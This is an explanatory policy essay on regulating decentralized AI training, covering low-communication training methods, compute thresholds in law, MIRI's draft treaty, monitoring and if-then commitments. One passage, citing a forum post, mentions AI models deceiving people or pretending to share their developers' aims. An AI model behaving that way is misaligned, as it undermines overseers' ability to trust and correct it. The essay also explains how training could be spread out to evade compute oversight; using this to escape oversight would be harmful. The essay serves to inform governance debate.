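# When and how strongly to regulate decentralized AI training

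## What decentralized training is and why it raises a question of timing

Decentralized training is a way of building a single AI model on computers that many independent parties own and link over the ordinary internet, with little or no central control. A few startups already do it, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research. They hope to pool enough hardware to build collectively owned models that could rival those of the big technology companies. But at the end of 2025 their largest training runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading models, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI.

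Decentralized training concerns governments because several laws on advanced AI apply only above a certain amount of training computation, and officials can enforce these laws most easily when the computation happens in a few large buildings with known owners. Decentralized training could one day make enforcement harder, and people disagree about whether governments should act yet.

### Training on many chips

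A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, and calculates a small correction for each parameter. It applies these corrections, then repeats the process with the next batch. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through roughly 235,000 of these updates.

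Engineers measure the size of this job in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a total, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that pace, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take the chip about 10,000 years, so developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

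The usual way to divide the work among chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each batch, the copies exchange and average their corrections so that they stay identical. This exchange is the bottleneck. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one, so the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting. Specialized high-speed links keep the wait tolerable inside a data center, but home connections are far too slow. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single update of a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run 5,000 years.

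### Training over slow links

Low-communication training gets around this by letting the copies drift apart for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low communication", which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works roughly like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone, on its own data, for up to about 500 steps.
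3. Each then sends the others the total change in its parameters since the last exchange, usually in compressed form.
4. The network averages these changes, applies the result to the shared model, and the next round begins.

Participants can use crude compression, such as rounding each number to 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 32, or sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round.

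Kryś and colleagues assume that an exchange over the public internet takes 60 seconds. If the chips make an exchange after every four-second batch, they do useful work 6.25% of the time, but if they make one every 500 batches, or about every 33 minutes, that share rises above 97%. Real runs have come fairly close to this. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines spread over several continents, they worked alone for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for seven.

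Drifting copies learn a little less efficiently than synchronized ones, and the gap grows with the number of participants, though its size is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in computation. Extending that trend to 10,000 participants gives a sixfold cut, which Epoch AI itself calls a naive extrapolation. Kryś and colleagues are more optimistic, noting that DiLoCo has matched or beaten ordinary training in some settings and that it does better as models get larger. Both accounts rest partly on the same 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, and they are compatible, because efficiency can improve with model size and still fall as participants are added. A project that tried to reach the frontier, meaning the scale of the most capable models, with thousands of small contributors would face both effects.

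Two other techniques make it possible for more contributors to take part. One splits the model across machines so that none has to hold all of it, as Pluralis Research does. The other is used in a later phase of training, when a model learns to reason by attempting a problem many times and receiving a score for each attempt. Contributors' machines can generate these attempts, which takes much of the computing time. A machine that does only this sends back text and scores, which is far less data than a full set of corrections. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for a model called INTELLECT-2.

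### Distributed and decentralized training

Large companies can use the same methods to get enough power. The biggest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and it is hard to find that much power in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues propose the term "distributed training" for cases like this, where one organization coordinates computers at several distant sites. They reserve "decentralized" for training on computers that a community contributes, without a central coordinator, as with INTELLECT-1.

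The difference matters a great deal to a regulator because GPT-4.5 has one company behind it that can answer questions, pay a fine or halt a run, while a truly decentralized run might have no such party. In practice, decentralization is a matter of degree. Read strictly, the definition would exclude even INTELLECT-1, since one company ran the project, and Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network had yet become fully decentralized. Several developers are aiming for full decentralization, in the form of a permissionless network that anyone could join without approval. Participants would check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and if some machines dropped out, the rest would reorganize and continue.

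### Why laws count computation

Legislators who want to single out the most dangerous models cannot test a model's abilities before it exists, but they can set a threshold for the computation used to train it. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and Heim and Koessler argue that the figure is hard to cheat on because using less computation normally produces a weaker model. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can confirm the amount without seeing the developer's code or data. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold would not affect universities and small firms. And until recently, the necessary chips were in a few data centers that were easy to spot.

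Computation is a crude measure of danger. More of it tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk, but each link is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, only as a first filter, followed by closer tests of a model's abilities. Maldonado is more critical in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She sees no strong technical basis for the thresholds now in use, partly because developers can derive a small, cheap model from a large one and keep much of its ability.

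Decentralized training preserves some of these advantages. It does not reduce the number of operations a capable model needs, so the count is as good a guide to capability as before. But the count is harder to confirm, because with thousands of contributors there may be no single cloud company to ask. A large total also no longer implies a rich developer, since many people share the cost.

### The thresholds in law

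The United States was the first government to adopt a compute threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. Such a reporting duty suits a single large data center better than a network of volunteers. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and its 2026 successor, Order 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation and does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

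The European Union's threshold is lower and still in force. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 FLOP, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

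The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also move the threshold as technology changes, but the official text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 27, 2026, still has the original figure. Experts and EU governments had urged an update by April, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

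California's SB 53, which is in force, keeps the American threshold of 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers above the threshold must publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have enacted laws with the same threshold, and Maldonado notes that a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would write it into federal law.

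Decentralized projects have come nowhere near these upper thresholds. The largest runs in Epoch AI's survey used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and even the top of that range passes only the EU's lowest tier. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. They also required a yearly review of the law's definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. In effect, they chose to wait without specifying what evidence would lead them to act.

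### When to act, and how strongly

Governments have to decide when to regulate decentralized training (now, at some agreed signal, or not at all) and how strongly, from gathering information to outright prohibition. These choices affect each other because every measure has a lead time between the decision to adopt it and the moment it works. If a government waits for proof of danger, its remedy may come too late, and there may be nobody it can order to stop a permissionless network that is already running. But if it acts early, it has to write rules without knowing what form the technology will finally take, and it may burden hobbyists and researchers to prevent a danger that never comes.

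The principle of proportionality helps with the second choice. It is a general principle of EU law, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses it to interpret the duties of AI developers. Lawyers commonly divide it into three tests:

- **Suitability:** the measure must actually help to achieve its aim. A duty that only law-abiding projects would obey may do little against a malicious one.
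- **Necessity:** no milder measure would achieve the aim as well. If a simple notice to a regulator would do, a license is too much.
- **Balance:** the burden must not outweigh the harm that the measure prevents. Here the costs to people who pose no danger count in full.

Under the third test, the right strength of regulation depends on timing, because the harm a measure can prevent depends on how capable decentralized models are. A rule that is excessive at today's scale could become reasonable within a few years.

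Some people would restrict decentralized training now, while the networks are small and still have identifiable organizers. Others would first build monitoring capacity, meaning the legal powers, data, staff and tools to see who trains what, and would decide in advance which warning signs should trigger stronger measures. A third group would leave decentralized training alone, because it is so far behind the frontier and because it might reduce a few large companies' control over AI.

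## The case for acting now

The fullest argument for early rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its researchers fear that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, and they want governments to be able to stop training runs that might produce such AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes fifteen ways governments could lose that ability, including chip smuggling, the release of a dangerous model, and training spread across many small sites.

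Applied to decentralized training, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers can, in principle, carry out a large training run outside the data centers that governments know about.
2. The tools for catching such a run take years to prepare.
3. Once a dangerous model is public, nobody can recall it.
4. Some early measures cost little.

If all four are true, a government that prepares early risks only a modest expense, while one that waits for a dangerous decentralized model will learn of it too late. Like the case for buying insurance, this argument requires only a real chance that decentralized training will catch up with the leading companies. Barnett adds that nobody can identify the last safe moment ahead of time, because no one knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to act early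 instead of waiting for clearer signals.

### A draft treaty with low limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, take this reasoning furthest. Also at MIRI, they have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its rules on training depend on the size of the run:

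| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer discloses its code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
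| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

A second set of rules covers hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days from the start of the treaty to find these clusters, register them and move them where necessary.

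These limits are far below the frontier. The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's, and it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also expect developers to keep finding more efficient methods. The computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, so a fixed limit permits better and better models unless governments lower it or restrict research. The treaty would do both if necessary.

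The limit on hardware follows from the limit on training. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore run small experiments but could not complete a prohibited training run in any practical time. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that governments can easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They expect even the limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce, and they describe many of the numbers in the draft as their best guesses.

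The two-year figure assumes that owners of small clusters do not combine them. To prevent that, the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Read literally, this definition would make a decentralized run illegal once its volunteers' combined hardware exceeded 16 H100-equivalents, unless they moved the hardware into declared facilities. The largest runs in Epoch AI's survey, which fall between the treaty's two main thresholds, would also need permission from inspectors at the training site, but a volunteer network has no such site. The treaty would have governments restrict research that makes compliance harder to verify, and Barnett gives advances in distributed training as an example. In practice, these rules would end decentralized training at its present scale.

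No such treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one is lacking. Komaitis (2026) reports in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call for stronger controls on frontier AI in September 2026. They asked for mandatory testing before release and proposed exploring an international institution that could help with verification. These measures fall far short of a ban led by Washington and Beijing, and Komaitis supports the testing but has doubts about the institution.

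A single country could not get the same result by adopting the treaty's limits on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The limits are therefore a poor model for national law, even for someone who shares MIRI's fears. But the four premises do not depend on the treaty and could still justify smaller steps.

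### Whether anyone would hide a large run

Rahman (2026), also a MIRI researcher, concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could exceed every current or proposed compute threshold on hardware too small for the proposed registration rules to cover, though at extra cost. Rahman simulated this using published experiments and did not train a model.

Rahman's finding supports the first premise, but it concerns an organization that distributes training across its own hardware to escape oversight, not a network of volunteers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paper calls the costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for those with a reason to build frontier AI. For the highest thresholds, the costs run to billions of dollars. By contrast, Kryś, Sharma and Egan estimated in 2025 that the main decentralized training startups had raised about $145 million in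 total.

An organization with billions to spend could train the same model more cheaply in an ordinary data center. It would pay more for decentralized training only if it wanted to hide the run, and at present it has little reason to. The United States dropped its reporting duty for large clusters in 2025, and the EU and California allow very large runs if the developer meets certain obligations. A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would create a much stronger reason to hide them. Rahman's result therefore matters most to governments that intend to impose strict limits, because they would need ways to detect evasion before the limits took effect. It gives a government with light rules much less reason to act now.

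People may also develop these methods for reasons unrelated to evasion. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents distributed training as an opportunity for Europe, where no single site has enough power, chips are few and scattered, and governments struggle to agree on a shared project. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a method meant to let networks of smaller actors train capable models. It notes that governments can regulate computation because it is concentrated and easy to detect, and says that decentralized training "attacks this bottleneck directly".

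If such projects succeed, officials could lose sight of large runs even if no one tries to hide them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could happen within a decade if distributed training continues to scale, though Kryś and colleagues consider it unclear whether training over slow links can keep up with the frontier. For now, the best-known projects have named organizers and publish their results, so regulators can ask them what they are doing.

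### Which measures take years

The second premise is true of only some measures. The slowest are security features built into chips, which could show where a chip is and whether its owner is using it for training. Scher and colleagues expect that versions able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and manufacturers would then need more time to build them into new chips or add them to old ones. Meanwhile, companies keep selling chips without them. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, so it remains even if trackable chips outnumber them.

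Cloud companies could also help by checking who rents their chips and why. A developer might split one large run into smaller jobs across several providers, so that no provider sees the total. Kryś and colleagues, who take no position on whether decentralization is good or bad, judged in 2025 that work on customer checks was moving too slowly to address this risk. Detecting a split run would be difficult unless providers shared information, which governments would also have to arrange.

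Other measures need no new technology. A legislature can require the organizer of a large training run to notify a regulator, or protect employees who report a secret one. MIRI considers whistleblower protections especially easy to adopt because they require no technical research. Postponing these rules is therefore less risky than postponing work on chips. A long preparation time is a reason to begin preparing, but it does not by itself justify restricting training in the meantime.

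### Models that nobody can recall

The third premise is the most secure. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running a finished copy takes only a few. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once thousands of people had downloaded a dangerous model, a government trying to stop its use would have to monitor everyone with a small cluster of chips. Deleting the original would not help. Even if the developer had never released the model, there is no proven way to show a rival country that every copy is gone. Barnett considers the spread of distributed training difficult to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

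Decentralized training makes the problem worse. In the data-parallel method, every contributor has a full copy of the model, so there may be no separate release at which a regulator could step in. A company that trains a model can at least test it before releasing it. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes how the startup Thinking Machines did this with Inkling, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Outside organizations tested the model, and the company also trained versions to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models give. In a permissionless network, there may be no one with the authority to order such tests or to withhold a model that fails them.

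However, the same difficulty applies to every open model, including those that companies train in large, visible data centers. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could not stop people from using powerful models that are already public. Decentralized projects are far behind the frontier, so a dangerous open model is currently much more likely to come from a company. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already obtain. By that standard, the third premise justifies special rules for decentralized training only when volunteer networks can build something more dangerous than the models that companies give away. A rule covering all open models would address the danger sooner.

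### How cheap the early measures are

Barnett's program includes tracking chips, funding research on monitoring, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, and opening talks between the United States and China. He expects these steps to cost relatively little, which is plausible for research, talks and reporting by a few large companies.

Some of Barnett's other proposals would burden people who take part in decentralized training. He suggests that governments restrict small buyers from purchasing AI chips directly and encourage them to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would keep the hardware where officials can monitor it, but it would also deprive volunteer networks of the independently owned machines they depend on. He would also require new AI chips to prove their location to function. If developers still spread dangerous training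 runs over small clusters, internet providers might have to search for suspicious patterns of data traffic, which Barnett concedes a skilled adversary could disguise.

Restraining AI also has political drawbacks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments should be in a position to restrain AI, but raises the concern that many international schemes for doing so would concentrate power, and that democracies might unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. Scher and colleagues accept similar drawbacks in their treaty, including some risk of authoritarian abuse and the loss of the American lead in AI, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. A reader who considers the chance much smaller could agree with all four premises and still reject the treaty as disproportionate. The case for Barnett's less burdensome steps depends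 less on that estimate, because a small burden can be justified to guard against an unlikely disaster.

### Early action without a halt

Barnett argues that governments would need nearly the same equipment to slow AI development, or to require certain safety techniques, as to stop it. He admits that this equipment would be less useful to a government that relied on lawsuits after the fact or on companies' own safety reports. Rejecting a halt does not affect the third premise, because copying a model is just as easy either way. The second still supports early work on chip security, and the fourth still supports the cheaper measures. The first is much weaker, because developers have less reason to hide without strict limits. Together, the premises still support preparing early, but they give little reason to restrict volunteer networks now.

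Many American legislators want part of this preparation for a different reason. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March 2026 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Its supporters cite protecting the American lead in AI, a goal nearly opposite to a halt. The bill would require a way to check where the chips are, such as inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. The semiconductor industry's association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

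*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that by July the bill's backers expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defense bill. In mid-November it was still under consideration there. The Senate had voted unanimously in May for a program to encourage whistleblowers to report chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

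These bills would help regulate decentralized training only indirectly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central provision of the committee's version, which gives officials up to a year to require tracking of chips that go to foreign countries or change hands within them. Officials could not use that tracking to find out who was pooling chips inside the United States. But once manufacturers had built location checks for exports, a later government could extend them to domestic chips much sooner than if it had to start from nothing.

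Some researchers favor early preparation on more general grounds. The think tank IFP has published 23 recommendations for dealing with AI that automates AI research. Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, calls them "low-regret" ideas, meaning they should be worth having however the technology develops. They include faster work on verification, better options for international cooperation, and measures to extend the American lead. Clark compares the present situation to driving a car that has an accelerator but no brake. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should prepare to regulate but not do so yet. It warns that strict early rules could push AI development to countries with less oversight, and that general appeals to caution give officials little idea of what to restrict.

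## The case for building monitoring capacity and waiting for warning signs

Governments rarely have conclusive evidence about a new AI risk when they have to decide how to respond. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects comes slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, prepared with more than 100 experts, describes the dilemma but recommends no particular policy.

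Governments could fund monitoring of decentralized training now and wait to restrict it until agreed warning signs appear. This works only if officials can detect a dangerous training run in advance and act on that information, and both are harder with a volunteer network than with a company.

### Keeping track of a dozen companies

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to oversee AI, argue in the 2025 Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that officials can still see the training runs that matter. They expect hardly any increase in the number of owners if companies replace giant data centers with many small ones, a change that some people feared would make governments lose track of who owned which chips. Only about a dozen companies have data centers that could supply enough computation for a frontier model,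 even across several sites.

A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how heavily customers use their machines and how much data they send, so they know who is renting computing power in bulk. If they shared this information, a developer could not hide a large run by dividing it among them. Building the sites secretly would also be difficult, because each would still be large and the work of laying fiber-optic cables between them would be visible.

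This argument is about distributed training by large companies, even though the article uses the word "decentralized". It is much less reassuring about volunteer networks. When thousands of people each own a few chips, none of them makes a purchase big enough to attract attention, and low-communication training lets them use their existing internet connections. Cloud companies would have records of contributors who rent their machines, but not of those who own their hardware.

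At present, the main protection against volunteer networks is that they are too weak to matter. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. He was less sure about reinforcement learning, which could become a larger part of training. In this phase, a model attempts tasks and its attempts are scored, and Prime Intellect spread that work over many machines for INTELLECT-2.

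Kryś and colleagues consider volunteer networks and write that governments might never need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defenses against the models it does produce. The defenses are necessary because a network that always trails the advancing frontier by a few years will eventually build models as capable as today's best. The lag only delays those models, and whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly people can, for example, fix the software flaws that such a model could exploit.

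A government would have to check regularly whether these conditions hold by measuring how far behind the networks are and how well the defenses work. Kryś and colleagues could not say how large a decentralized run might become, and called for a precise estimate of the computing power that people could pool from consumer chips and from small and medium-sized clusters.

### Measuring once and measuring regularly

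The general case for government monitoring of AI predates most decentralized training projects. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments use regular statistics to manage inflation and road traffic but rely on occasional meetings with experts to understand AI. It defined measurement as reducing uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement so that officials notice changes.

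Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018, a research project called Gender Shades tested several companies' systems and found that they worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. The following year, a US government institute tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. These studies were valuable, but each measured the systems at a single point in time, and companies update them constantly. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

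Epoch AI's survey of decentralized runs is a similar snapshot, and Epoch AI, a private research group, has no duty to repeat it. A government that planned to wait for warning signs would need to run its own survey regularly. Whittlestone and Clark recommend tracking who controls the main inputs to AI, including skilled people, data and computing power. They do not ask for access to companies' secrets, and much of this information is in published papers and code. That approach suits today's decentralized projects, which publish their results, but it would miss a project that stopped publishing.

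They also suggest that governments keep control of the core data and tools, even if universities or companies do some of the work. Otherwise, industry may design the measurements to suit itself. They would start with small pilot projects for officials facing a particular decision, because a new monitoring office could easily produce figures that nobody uses. Without monitoring, they predict, new AI systems would surprise officials and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". If they are right, people who want to protect volunteer networks from excessive rules also have a reason to support monitoring.

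### If-then commitments

Information protects people only if somebody acts on it. An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model gains a certain ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model gave this person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%, it would have crossed what he calls a tripwire. The developer could then release the model only in a form that prevented determined users from extracting such help, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists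 would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do these things should not keep the model.

Such a promise is attractive because people can agree to it while disagreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. Because tests are imperfect, Karnofsky recommends making the safeguards mandatory once a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire.

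Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, and many of these plans contain if-then commitments. Several developers acted on such commitments that year, strengthening their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds. Bengio and colleagues still consider the plans' effectiveness uncertain. Outsiders have little information for checking compliance, no standard external audit exists, and companies kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments better than others.

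Karnofsky expects voluntary commitments will not be enough, since companies have strong commercial reasons to break them. He thinks regulation, and probably international coordination, will eventually be necessary. In the meantime, he would let companies include a clause that releases them if a competitor without such commitments is close to building a more capable model.

This scheme is hard to apply to a volunteer network. If every contributor holds a full copy of the model, the network's normal operation would break the promise about secure storage. If no one is in charge, there is also no one who can make the promise.

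A government could commit in advance to act when a warning sign appears. For example, it could announce that once decentralized runs reached a certain size, their organizers would have to notify a regulator and arrange safety tests. Officials would need to be able to observe the warning sign before the model became dangerous, so it could be the computing power a network had gathered. Choosing the right indicators and thresholds is difficult, and Karnofsky (2024) wrote a separate paper on possible tripwires for companies. The measures would also have to take effect while the network still had an organizer who could comply.

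Governments might also see a warning sign and do nothing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise that someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share their developers' aims. According to the post, models have since done these things or come close, yet development continues. No one actually made this promise, but the example shows how easily people get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them.

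A legislature could guard against this by writing the trigger into law, so that the measure takes effect automatically unless lawmakers vote to stop it. California's annual review of SB 53 would be a good time to add one. An automatic measure could turn out to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold may trigger precautions before anyone has studied a model closely, as long as regulators can lift them if closer study shows that the model is safe.

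### When asking for evidence becomes an excuse

The most serious objection to this approach is that waiting for evidence has often meant doing nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares calls for evidence in AI policy with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco urged Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The paper also criticizes a well-known article in favor of evidence-based AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article was later updated with a note that some affiliations were missing, but the note did not list them.

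Even honest researchers may produce a misleading picture, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues note that this good record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. A harmless record would be equally weak evidence that decentralized training is safe, because the models it has produced to date are too far behind the frontier to cause the catastrophes people fear.

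Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be "a legitimate (but not necessarily decisive) argument to postpone substantive regulation", but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these rules produce the missing information.

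This distinction answers much of the objection, because a government that waits without collecting evidence can wait indefinitely, while one that requires developers to report what they are doing will eventually learn something it has to confront. The fifteen measures that Casper and colleagues propose include registering advanced models, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents, and documenting how a developer could shut a model down. Developers would also have to document how much computing power they used, who supplied it and where it was. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared, including the United States, China and the EU, fully required this documentation of computing power.

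AI researchers from around the world support the same general approach in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They write that policymakers could greatly help research on AI risks by setting up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

Casper and colleagues believe the burden would be light, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments. That argument does not apply to a volunteer project with few staff and no lawyers. A short registration form might be reasonable for such a project, but a full risk assessment would not. Developers may also worry that reports will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that evidence-based policy should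 work this way.

Barnett supports many of the same measures and also suggests permanent inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants, and regular interviews with AI companies' employees. But he doubts that the results would give governments enough warning, because tests often miss important abilities and researchers do not know how to translate a test score into a level of risk. He therefore disagrees with the supporters of waiting largely about how often a government that waits will act too late.

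### The value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar problem with irreversible choices. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land. Building destroys the wild land permanently, while waiting leaves the option to build later. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more about the land's value, they should be more reluctant to build than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, because keeping the choice open has value in itself.

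Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today, but next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now gives an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises increases the expected profit to $773 in today's money. The company loses a year of sales but avoids the risk of owning a factory that never pays for itself.

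A government may regret a strict rule on decentralized training if the threat never appears, but it can repeal the rule, as President Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public, so Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible losses favors caution about any training run that might produce one. The case for waiting is strongest while decentralized runs are too small to produce such a model, because a government can allow them for another year, learn from what happens, and still restrict them later.

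### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how good a government has to be at spotting danger for waiting to make sense. Its numbers are illustrative and not based on estimates of the real risk.

Suppose that a rule costs C and prevents the harm completely if it is in place in time. A threat from decentralized training emerges with probability p. If the government has waited, it usually notices the threat in time and pays C for the rule then. But with probability q it misses the threat or reacts too late, and society suffers a loss of L. The expected costs are:

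- **Acting now:** C
- **Waiting:** p[(1 − q)C + qL]

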